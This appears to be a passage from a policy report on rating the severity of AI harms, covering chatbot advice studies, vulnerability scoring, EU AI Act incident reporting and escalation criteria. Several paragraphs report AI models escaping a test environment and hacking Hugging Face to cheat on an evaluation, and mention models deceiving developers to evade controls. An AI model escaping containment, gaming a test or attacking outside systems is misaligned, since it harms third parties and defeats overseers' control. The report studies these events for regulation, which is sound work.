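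The UN's criteria don't mention duration or ease of detection, but both affect the result through the other factors. Suppose a faulty update causes the hospital's 10 missed cancers a year. The model will have missed about one cancer if doctors discover the fault within a month, but 20 if they take two years, and on the earlier assumption four of those 20 patients will die. The retailer will probably find its worthless items at the next stocktake, but the hospital may learn of a missed cancer only when the patient comes back with symptoms, by which time the disease is harder to treat.

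Slow detection increases the number of victims and makes the harm harder to reverse. A rater who adds a separate penalty for slow detection should check that the victim count doesn't already include the extra victims.

The remaining factor, vulnerability, can mean either that some people are more likely to suffer a failure or that the same failure hurts them more. Suppose that 180 of the hospital's 200 cancer patients have lighter skin and 20 have darker skin, and that the model misses 7 cancers in the first group and 3 in the second. The overall miss rate is still 5%, but it is about 4% for lighter skin and 15% for darker skin, which is a difference in likelihood. Severity differs if some patients can't afford a second opinion, because a miss that another doctor would have caught may then be fatal.

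Under the commentary to Principle 18 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should understand "the specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations" and pay special attention to groups at greater risk of vulnerability or marginalisation. They should also repeat the assessment when circumstances change, such as when they enter a new market. Saeri and colleagues use expert ratings of how vulnerable whole sectors are to each AI risk, but these ratings don't capture differences between people within a sector, such as two patients at the same hospital.

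### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch childcare benefits case is an example of vulnerability in the second sense. The tax authority stopped paying benefits to families it wrongly suspected of fraud and demanded that they repay what they had already received, often tens of thousands of euros. Those demands were the main cause of the families' debts. A demand for €30,000 is only level 2 ("minor") on the MIT scale, but a low-income family may need many years to pay it.

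Even without a repayment demand, losing the benefit can push a poor family into debt. Suppose two families each lose a benefit of €500 a month. The first had an income of €2,600 including the benefit, and has unavoidable costs of €2,500. It is now €400 short every month, so after a year it owes €4,800 plus interest. The second had an income of €6,000 including the benefit, and has unavoidable costs of €3,500, so it can still save €2,000 a month. Both families have lost €6,000 in a year, so both losses are level 1 on the MIT scale.

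Economists often allow for this by assuming that what matters is the proportion of income that someone loses, not the amount. A common version uses logarithms:

$$\text{severity of a loss} \approx \ln\left(\frac{\text{income before}}{\text{income after}}\right)$$

The formula gives about 0.21 for the first family and 0.09 for the second, so the first family's loss is roughly two and a half times as severe. The real difference is probably larger, because the formula doesn't account for the point at which a family can no longer pay its rent.

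Debt also makes the harm harder to reverse. If the authority admitted its mistake after a year and paid the first family €6,000, the money might cover the debt and the interest, but it would not bring back a home the family had lost in the meantime.

Adjusting severity for people's circumstances requires information about them that outsiders rarely have. A tax authority is an exception because it already knows what families earn. Before stopping payments or demanding money back, it could have worked out which households could not cope and asked an official to check those cases first.

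### The same advice for different people

The clearest experimental evidence on context comes from *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether seemingly safe chatbot advice about health and money still looks safe to an evaluator who knows about the person asking.

The study used 48 questions based on Reddit posts about eight themes, such as managing debt and buying a home. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as low income, chronic illness and social isolation. Three chatbots (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answered the questions without seeing the profiles.

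A fourth language model, OpenAI's o3, then scored the answers twice, once for a generic user and once for the person in a profile. It based each overall score, from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), on how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards.

Without a profile, the answers typically scored 5, or "safe". With a profile, the score was 5 or 6 for clients with low vulnerability. For those with medium vulnerability, the score for financial advice changed little, but the score for health advice fell to 4. For highly vulnerable clients, the score fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for both kinds of advice and all three chatbots.

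In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues found that telling the chatbot about the user reduced the problem but did not remove it. They added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. With more facts, the scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, but they were still about a point lower than the scores the judge gave without the profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts professionals considered most relevant and those ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were nearly the same. For health questions, their top five shared 4.5 facts on average.

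These results support the claim that context matters, but they don't measure its effect on severity alone. The score combines severity with likelihood and safeguards, so in this report's terms it is closer to a rating of risk. Kempermann and colleagues also did not validate the judge against human experts. The judge is a language model, and it might lower its score partly because a long list of hardships sounds alarming, whether or not those hardships make the advice more dangerous. Control profiles with hardships irrelevant to the question would help rule this out.

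*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) later applied the method from *Safe for Whom?* to real users instead of imaginary ones, this time with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge. The researchers collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, of which 15,555 were about health, and had the judge score the health conversations. For 5,657 of the health conversations, the user had revealed lasting health-related facts in earlier chats. The researchers compiled those facts into a profile and had the judge score the conversation again with the profile to read.

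| Country | High-risk without profile | High-risk with profile |
|---|---|---|
| India | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 36.5% | 51.1% |

About a quarter of the conversations that the judge rated low-risk without the profile were rated high-risk with it. Random variation in the judge's scores probably explains some of this, but it should raise scores about as often as it lowers them. In every country, roughly three times as many conversations were rated less safe with the profile as were rated safer.

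The biggest change was in advice about fitness and lifestyle. Depending on the country, 28% to 38% of these conversations were high-risk without profiles, compared with 55% to 68% with them. This makes sense because fasting or lifting heavy weights is usually harmless for a healthy adult but can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer, a recent operation or an eating disorder. The high-risk share rose less for questions about symptoms, partly because the judge already considered many of those answers risky.

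The percentages shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT users in general, because the participants were crowdworkers and the conversations with profiles were riskier than average even before the judge saw the profiles. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also didn't observe whether anyone came to harm. One of them read 128 of the conversations that the judge had rated high-risk without a profile, and found a concrete fault in every one. This gives the judge's ratings some support, although a reader who knows that an answer was rated high-risk may find faults more easily.

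Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that chatbots should use what they know about a user to add warnings and referrals, just as they already use it to adapt tone and content. They acknowledge the drawback that the system has to read and keep more personal information, and suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire or remain under the user's control.

### Context in a formula

Computer security faces a similar problem, since the same software flaw can be an emergency for one organisation and a minor nuisance for another. The usual way to rate such flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that helps security teams respond to incidents, owns the system. Version 4 has three groups of metrics that affect the score.

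| Group | What it describes | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The flaw itself, such as how an attacker can reach it and what damage an attack could do | Software vendors and researchers |
| Threat | Whether attackers have a working method or already use it | The organisation that uses the software |
| Environmental | How that organisation has set up the software and how much depends on it | The organisation that uses the software |

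In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification, the base score combines the base metrics with default threat and environmental values, which are set to the highest severity. An organisation can replace these defaults with what it knows about current attacks and its own systems, which usually lowers the score.

*Worked Examples*, a practitioner's guide to severity scoring, shows how context changes the score of a flaw in Erlang/OTP, a software platform. The flaw is in the component that lets administrators log in remotely, and it allows an attacker to run code without logging in. Its base score is 10.0, the maximum. In one organisation's environment, the same flawed code scores 5.9, which is low enough to fix it during scheduled maintenance rather than as an emergency. Both scores are the practitioner's own calculations.

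The threat metrics in CVSS reflect whether attackers already exploit a flaw, which mainly affects how likely an attack is, not how much damage it would do. A score that includes them is therefore not purely a measure of severity, although NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, describes CVSS as measuring severity, not risk. Someone who wants to assess severity alone should combine the base and environmental metrics and leave the threat metrics at their default.

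### OWASP's version for AI agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which adapts CVSS for AI agents that can plan and take actions with other software. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to March 2026.

OWASP assumes that an agent's abilities make ordinary software flaws more severe. Its example is SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run database commands by entering them in an input field. In a reporting tool that can only display data, it might have a CVSS score of 8.0. The same flaw is more serious in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

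To put this into numbers, an assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each of ten factors. These include how far it can act without human approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it remembers earlier sessions and whether it can modify itself. The full formula is:

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left(B + (10 - B) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\right) \times M$$

Here $B$ is the CVSS base score and $F$ is the sum of the ten factors. $T$ depends on whether attackers have a method for exploiting the flaw, and is 0.97 by default. $M$ depends on the safeguards, and ranges from 1 if they are weak or absent to 0.67 if they are strong.

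Suppose the reporting tool has none of the ten factors, the agent's factor scores add up to 7, and both have weak safeguards. The tool's score stays at 8.0, which OWASP classes as high. The agent's score rises to 8.0 + 2.0 × 0.7 × 0.97, or about 9.4, which is critical.

The formula gives less sensible results at the extremes. One of OWASP's scored examples is an agent that coordinates other agents and has a factor sum of 9.5. With the default threat value and weak safeguards, any flaw in that agent scores at least 9.2, however trivial it is, so a security team would see every flaw rated critical. Strong safeguards cap every score at 6.7, which is only medium. The final score of a serious flaw can therefore be well below its CVSS score, which OWASP calls a "risk floor". OWASP describes the value of 0.67 behind the 6.7 cap as provisional.

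A more basic limitation is that the ten factors describe the agent and not the people it might hurt. A hospital and a retailer using equally capable agents with the same flaw and the same base score would get the same AIVSS score. One of the factors is called "context", but it refers to how much the agent uses information about its surroundings to make decisions. AIVSS covers the technical side of context but leaves out gravity, vulnerability and access to a remedy, which made the hospital's errors worse than the shop's.

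### Comparing scores from different settings

Adjusting scores for context makes them harder to compare. If a hospital rates the same vision model's errors at level 3 and a retailer rates them at level 1, a regulator who sees only the two scores might conclude that they use different models. The regulator also couldn't tell whether a low score came from a harmless setting or a lenient assessor.

Organisations can publish both the base score and the adjusted one, and CVSS already has labels to distinguish them. CVSS-B marks a score based on the base metrics alone, while an added T, E or both means that the score also includes threat or environmental metrics (Rapid7, 2023). Readers can then compare base scores between organisations and use adjusted scores for decisions within one.

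Two scores can also be more informative than either alone. OWASP discusses a flaw that scores 2.1 under CVSS and 7.1 under AIVSS. The large gap indicates that the main problem is how much the agent can do, and OWASP recommends restricting the agent's powers instead of concentrating on a patch. That advice is sensible if similar flaws are likely to turn up, but seems odd if a patch would remove the flaw completely. Someone who saw only the 7.1 would not know there was a choice between patching the flaw and restricting the agent. OWASP makes recording the base score optional, though, and warns that AIVSS and CVSS base scores are not directly comparable.

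NVD publishes base assessments and leaves the other two metric groups to users. Christopher Turner, a senior adviser to the NVD programme, complains in README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed* that organisations tend to rely on the base metrics alone, which the specification's designers did not intend. The CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends adding the other two groups and explains how to do so in stages.

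The harm done by ignoring context depends on what the base score represents. In CVSS it represents the worst case, so an organisation that ignores context will mostly waste effort on flaws that can't hurt it much. In the chatbot studies, the score given without a user profile is closer to that of an average user, so anyone who relies on it will underestimate the danger to the most vulnerable people, which is a worse mistake.

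Copying the worst-case approach would not work for general-purpose AI. A vision model can end up in a cancer clinic, and a chatbot can end up advising someone in a crisis, so almost every failure would get the highest rating. For the vision model, it would be more useful to start with the error rates, broken down by skin colour and type of image. The hospital and the retailer could then each publish how those errors would affect the people they serve.

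Kempermann and colleagues' three levels of vulnerability suggest a practical format for chatbot scores. A developer could publish one score without a profile and one for each level, using the same fictional clients for every model. The scores would be comparable between models, and nobody would have to disclose their medical history.

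## Why deaths and infrastructure failures still need judgement

Deaths and wrecked power grids are clearly grave harms, but a company that has to report them must still judge whether its AI system caused the death or whether the damage to the grid is irreversible. Under some laws, it must also determine whether the number of deaths meets the legal threshold.

### The four outcomes in the EU's AI Act

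Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction of an AI system, or another incident involving one, that directly or indirectly causes one of four outcomes. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to this definition. Article 73 sets a reporting deadline for each outcome.

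| Outcome | Report due within |
|---|---|
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 days if the infringement is widespread |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

Death and harm to health fall under the same clause of the definition but have different reporting deadlines. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, these deadlines are outer limits, counted from the day the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) or the organisation using it becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report sooner if it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. After a death,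 it must do so as soon as it suspects a link. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

An infrastructure failure that kills nobody has a shorter reporting deadline than a death, so the deadlines don't rank the outcomes by severity. A likely reason is that a failing grid can go on hurting people while the authorities wait for a report.

### How the Commission reads "serious"

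According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), companies complained that they could not build reporting procedures around terms the Act leaves vague or undefined. The European Commission tried to clarify these terms in September 2025 with its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*.

The Commission took its examples of serious harm to health from the rules on medical devices. Such harm can include a hospital stay or a temporary impairment of a body structure or function. A broken wrist that heals in two months might therefore count, although it would be level 2, "minor", on the MIT scale.

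For property, the draft's main test is whether the damage leaves something unfit for its intended purpose. The cost of the damage is not decisive, although it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A destroyed €200 phone could therefore pass, while €40 million of damage to a €1 billion plant would fail because it is only 4%. The draft also mentions effects on people's livelihoods, which would help the case for counting the €830,000 the woman lost to the romance scam, but most of its property criteria concern objects that can be repaired or replaced.

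The clause on fundamental rights is the only one without the word "serious". The Commission nevertheless reads it narrowly: companies would report only infringements that interfere significantly with people's rights "on a large scale". It worries that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. One of its examples is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from particular ethnic backgrounds. Under this reading, a single false match that put one man in jail for ten days would probably not be reportable, even though it could count as severe under the United Nations test.

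### Two blackouts

A disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. The draft guidance sets a low bar for "serious", since one of its examples is simply disruption of social and economic activities. Whether a disruption qualifies therefore depends mostly on whether it is irreversible. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include the destruction of specialised equipment that isn't readily available, the contamination of soil or water, the permanent loss of essential records, and the disabling of a power substation that would take years to replace.

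Suppose an AI system controlling a power grid makes two mistakes. The first cuts power to a million people for five days in winter but damages no equipment. The second destroys a large transformer that takes two years to replace, but only 5,000 people lose power, and the operator restores it within 20 minutes by using a spare line.

| | Long blackout | Short blackout |
|---|---|---|
| People without power | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
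| Duration | 120 hours | 20 minutes |
| Person-hours without power | 120 million | About 1,700 |
| Serious under the draft | Yes | Yes, because it destroyed key infrastructure |
| Irreversible under the draft | No | Yes |
| Qualifies as a serious disruption of infrastructure under the Act | No | Yes |

The short blackout therefore qualifies as a serious incident and the long one doesn't, although the long one caused about 72,000 times as many person-hours without power. If someone died in the cold, the long blackout would become reportable as a death, with a deadline of ten days instead of two. Serious harm to health or property could also make it reportable.

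The irreversibility test may pick out the grid that most needs repair, but not the worse harm. Until the new transformer arrives, the grid has less spare capacity, and a second fault could cause a much bigger blackout. If the lost capacity adds a 2% chance of a blackout as bad as the long one, the expected harm is 2.4 million person-hours, only a fiftieth of the harm the long blackout has already done.

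Under the UN guide, reversibility depends on whether the people affected can return to their previous situation, while under the Commission's list it depends mostly on whether someone can rebuild the equipment, clean the soil or recover the records. The long blackout therefore counts as reversible on the Commission's list, even though a shop that goes bankrupt after five days without refrigeration may never reopen.

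The Commission wants an initial report within two days even if the company can't yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible. This is sensible because engineers may need longer than two days to find out what they can repair. It also means authorities would hear of some long blackouts that later turn out not to qualify.

### Which duties apply now

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission didn't publish a draft until 26 September. It invited comments until 7 November, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The firm expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December. Several lists in the draft still contain placeholders where examples should be.

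It is hard to say whether companies have to follow Article 73 yet. The article applies from 2 August 2026. The July amendments (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postpone most of the rules on high-risk AI systems but give no new date for Article 73. According to the law firm Steptoe, duties that the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates.

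However, Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. They now start in December 2027 for listed uses, which according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include sorting CVs and scoring people for loans, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The most natural reading seems to be that Article 73 is formally in force but binds nobody yet. The treatment of machinery fits this reading. Lawmakers want separate machinery rules modelled partly on Article 73, starting in August 2028 in line with the other high-risk rules.

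Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models have a clearer duty. Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the chapter containing this duty applies from August 2025, and enforcement starts in August 2026.

Even when the high-risk rules take effect, many deaths and blackouts will fall outside Article 73 of the AI Act. If the hospital's skin cancer model counts as a medical device, its provider will report deaths under the rules for medical devices and use Article 73 only to report infringements of fundamental rights. Article 73 does not cover AI systems built into cars and aircraft.

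The draft guidance makes a similar exception for AI used in electricity, water, gas, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure, because other EU laws already require reports of outages. One of these, the cybersecurity directive NIS2, requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. It covers severe operational disruption, reversible or not, so the operator in the long blackout would probably have to report it there. But under another passage in the draft, an irreversible outage reported under NIS2 also counts as a serious incident under the AI Act. The Commission will need to reconcile this passage with the exception so that grid companies know whether to report such outages under both laws.

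These exceptions may be reasonable, since they avoid duplicate reports of the same crash. But they mean the number of serious incidents reported under the AI Act will be a poor measure of how many people AI systems kill.

### A death after chatbot use

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August in *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. In its court filing, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had misused the product.

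Both sides agree that a person died, which is enough for level 3 on the MIT scale, but they disagree about what caused the death. Under the draft guidance, a malfunction is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. The relevant comparison is therefore with what would have happened if the chatbot had worked properly, not if there had been no chatbot. A lonely person might have been at risk even without a chatbot, but might have lived if the chatbot had ended the conversation and urged them to call someone.

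An indirect cause also counts. The Commission's example is an AI system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The Commission excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use, but includes harm from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. This would limit a defence like OpenAI's, because a company can forbid a use in its terms and still foresee it. It seems quite foreseeable that unhappy teenagers will confide in a chatbot that is available all night.

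A regulator who wants early warning needs much less evidence than a court deciding whether the company is responsible, so Article 73 requires only a suspected causal relationship after a death. Causation in a single case may never be more than suspected, even when the evidence across many cases is good.

Suppose that 100 out of a million distressed users would die by suicide in a year if a chatbot responded well, and that 110 die with the chatbot as it is. The numbers are invented, but the calculation is a standard one:

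$$\text{share due to the malfunction} = \frac{110 - 100}{110} \approx 9\%$$

The malfunction accounts for 10 additional deaths, but it may be impossible to tell which ones. If the company reported only proven cases, it might report none. If it reported every death of a user, 100 of its 110 reports would describe deaths that would have happened anyway. The 10 is also a net figure, so the chatbot could have caused 30 deaths and prevented 20.

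Someone deciding how much effort to spend on the chatbot should use the 10 additional deaths. For individual cases, it is better to record how bad the outcome was separately from how much the AI contributed to it. Combining them by rating each of the 110 deaths at 9% of the severity of a death would make every case look trivial.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. It belongs at level 4 on the MIT scale because it killed more than 100 people.

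AI's role is much less clear. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports Palantir's statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

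Whether the AI caused the strike depends on facts that are still missing. If the software recommended the school as a target because of its own error, and an officer simply approved it, the AI was a cause in the ordinary sense. If officers had already chosen the site from an old map, the strike might have happened in much the same way without any AI. A possibility between these two is that the software processed its data correctly but produced targets too quickly for anyone to check them. In that case, the strike might not have happened without the AI, even though nothing malfunctioned.

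Lowering the severity rating to reflect these doubts can make two very different events look the same. Suppose a rater thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the AI was a cause of the strike, and multiplies the 120 deaths by 0.25. The result is 30 deaths, which is level 3, the same rating as an accident in which an AI system had certainly killed 30 people. After the strike, investigators need to find out what happened, while after the accident they can start fixing the system.

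The strike falls outside the reporting laws for reasons unrelated to its severity. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes (Osborne Clarke's copy of the text). California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A ranking based only on legally reportable incidents would omit one of the deadliest events in which AI may have played a part.

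### How many deaths make a catastrophe

In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws. The EU has a Code of Practice that AI companies can sign to show how they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI has an internal definition of severe harm in its Preparedness Framework (2025).

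| Rule and term | Deaths or injuries | Damage | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | "Serious" harm to property, with no fixed sum | 2 to 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice, "serious incident" | As in the Act | As in the Act, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than \$1 billion | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
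| New York's RAISE Act as amended, "catastrophic risk" | As in California | As in California | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None, as it isn't a reporting rule |

New York's original bill set the line at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The amendments brought it down to California's figure.

The Code and Article 73 set the same deadlines for the outcomes they both cover. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists one additional deadline in the Code, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Companies must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

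California's threshold of 50 people defines a catastrophic risk, and a company must report harm that results from one. But the law also requires a report if even one person dies or is injured because a company loses control of an advanced model, or because someone steals or tampers with the model's weights. Even if no one is hurt, a company must report when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

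The definition also covers only three ways an advanced model might contribute to mass harm: giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. It would not cover 60 deaths from cancers that a hospital model missed because of a faulty update.

An event that kills 60 people could thus be a serious incident in the EU and a catastrophe in California, but fall short of what OpenAI calls severe. The top level of the MIT scale, "catastrophic", starts at more than a million deaths, about 20,000 times California's threshold. Experts who agree about what will happen could still give very different answers to a survey on how likely an AI catastrophe is, because they define "catastrophe" differently.

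The definitions don't differ consistently. OpenAI's threshold for deaths is far below MIT's catastrophic level, but its threshold for financial damage is at least as high. Dividing the financial threshold by the casualty threshold, as for the MIT scale, gives \$20 million per person killed or seriously injured for California and about \$100 million for OpenAI, using the lower end of both OpenAI ranges (\$100 billion and 1,000 people). At the bottom of MIT's top level, the figure is only about \$100,000 per death.

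OpenAI and California's legislature may not have intended these prices, but the numbers affect which events qualify. A cyberattack that costs \$2 billion and hurts nobody passes California's threshold. It would have to be at least 50 times as expensive to reach OpenAI's, whereas a disaster with 51 deaths would need only about 20 times as many victims.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

All these definitions depend mainly on harm that has occurred, so they don't easily capture warnings. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*).

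The OECD incident monitor's entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that nobody stole customer data. Judged by the known damage, the event would probably score no more than 2 on the MIT scale. Yet the models attacked a real company without being told to, for something as minor as a test score. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* treats the case as a sign of how hard it can be to contain powerful systems. The same behaviour could do far more damage if the next target were a hospital.

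OpenAI notified the AI Office, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) treats the incident as reportable but warns that future ones may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the Act may not have required the report.

There is a reasonable case against a duty to report. Nobody died, and nothing in the public accounts points to irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It is also unclear whether Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure. In addition, the Act excludes testing of models before they go on the market. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the term refers to planned trials, and OpenAI had not planned to test its models on Hugging Face's servers.

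The case in favour relies mostly on the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. A cyberattack by the company's own models fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach much better than any of the four outcomes in the Act. The argument for applying the testing exclusion would also be weaker if one of the models was already on sale in the EU. The exclusion is meant for research inside a laboratory, so it seems a poor fit for an attack on an outside company.

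For a company that has signed the Code, the better reading seems to be that it must report such an escape. A company that hasn't signed could argue that the Code can't add a fifth outcome to the four in the Act, and it might win. So whether regulators hear about the next such escape could depend on which company's model is involved.

The text of SB 53 helps explain why California officials saw no duty to report. Most of its reporting triggers require at least an injury. The deception trigger comes closest to applying, but escaping from a test environment doesn't necessarily involve deceiving the developer.

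*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Regulators evidently consider such incidents important even when the recorded harm is small.

### Fixed numbers and open wording

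Numerical thresholds are appealing because companies can't easily dispute them. If 51 people die in a single incident of a kind the law covers, the incident exceeds California's threshold, whether or not the company considers it "serious". Two regulators with the same facts should also reach the same conclusion.

A fixed threshold can exclude a worse incident and include a milder one. Suppose one incident kills 50 people and causes \$900 million in damage, while another seriously injures 51 people and damages nothing. The first is clearly worse, but only the second passes California's threshold, because its casualty threshold is *more* than 50 people and the state doesn't add casualties and damage together. Ten separate incidents with 20 deaths each would not pass either, although they would kill 200 people in total.

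A statute's numerical thresholds are also harder to apply in the first days after an incident than they look on paper. Hospitals may still be treating the injured, and nobody can precisely estimate damage of around \$1 billion within two weeks. The company often has the best information, but it also has an obvious interest in keeping the estimate low.

Open wording lets an official treat 50 deaths and \$900 million in damage as serious even if they fall just short of a fixed threshold. The same flexibility allows the Commission to include a broken wrist, exclude a five-day blackout and require infringements of rights to be large-scale, although the Act doesn't mention scale. Companies can't reliably predict such choices, so a cautious company may report everything while a less cautious one reports very little. Their totals would then differ even if their products were equally safe.

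For reporting duties, I think a low threshold for deaths combined with a list of warning signs would work better than either alone. One death with a suspected link to the AI would trigger a report, as in the EU, and so would certain events without victims, such as a model breaking out of a test environment or attacking a computer system on its own initiative. The Code's clause on cybersecurity and California's clause on deception already cover events without victims, but each covers only some of them.

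Such a rule would produce more reports, including many about deaths that the AI did not cause. The Commission worries about too much information, which is a fair concern for an authority with few staff. But the authority can read a weak report and set it aside, whereas it cannot act on an incident it never hears about. High thresholds make more sense for drastic measures such as taking a model off the market, where acting on a false alarm does more harm.

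## Harms that ratings of single incidents miss

A reporting rule with a threshold of one death still applies to each event separately. Some harm from AI is spread over many events, each too small to meet even a low threshold.

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) describes what happened to Maddie, a 23-year-old student who had posted a picture of herself and her boyfriend in a bar. One stranger told Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini. Another told it to swap the bikini for dental floss. Maddie and her friends reported the images to X, but she never got a response.

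A rater who looks only at Maddie's pictures will probably choose a low severity level, but Grok made roughly three million sexualised images within about two weeks.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) designed a flowchart for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, and tested how it would handle cases like this. (*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* is a shorter version of the paper.) Each incident ends in one of three outcomes: escalate, alert (other countries get information or support) or discard.

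| Criterion | Question | Result if yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause? | Continue |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | Continue |
| 3 | Has AI given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, have a dangerous model's weights leaked, or has a developer lost control of a system? | Escalate at once |
| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | Rate the group as a whole |
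| 5 | Has harm in any one category reached level 4 on the MIT scale? | Escalate |
| 6 | Does harm that crosses borders need an international response? | Escalate, or alert in milder cases |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm in one country affect others? | Escalate |
| 8 | Was this a near miss at level 4 or 5 that could recur in other systems? | Alert |

They then took ten real incidents through the flowchart, along with invented variants of each.

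| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | Level 4 |
| Grok's sexualised images | Escalate | Harm in many countries |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Harm in many countries |
| Influence campaign by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Level 4 to 5 as a group |
| Russian propaganda planted in AI training data | Escalate | Level 4 to 5 |
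| Exposed database of a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer | Alert | Near miss |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military use |
| School shooting in Canada after OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's chats | Discard | AI was not a cause |

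Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, picked the incidents and judged the results themselves, so the split of five, two and three doesn't measure how often such rules fail in practice. They chose several incidents because those cases were awkward, and two cases overlap because the planted propaganda is part of the influence campaign. They accept that other assessors might decide differently, and they want to repeat the exercise with policymakers and developers.

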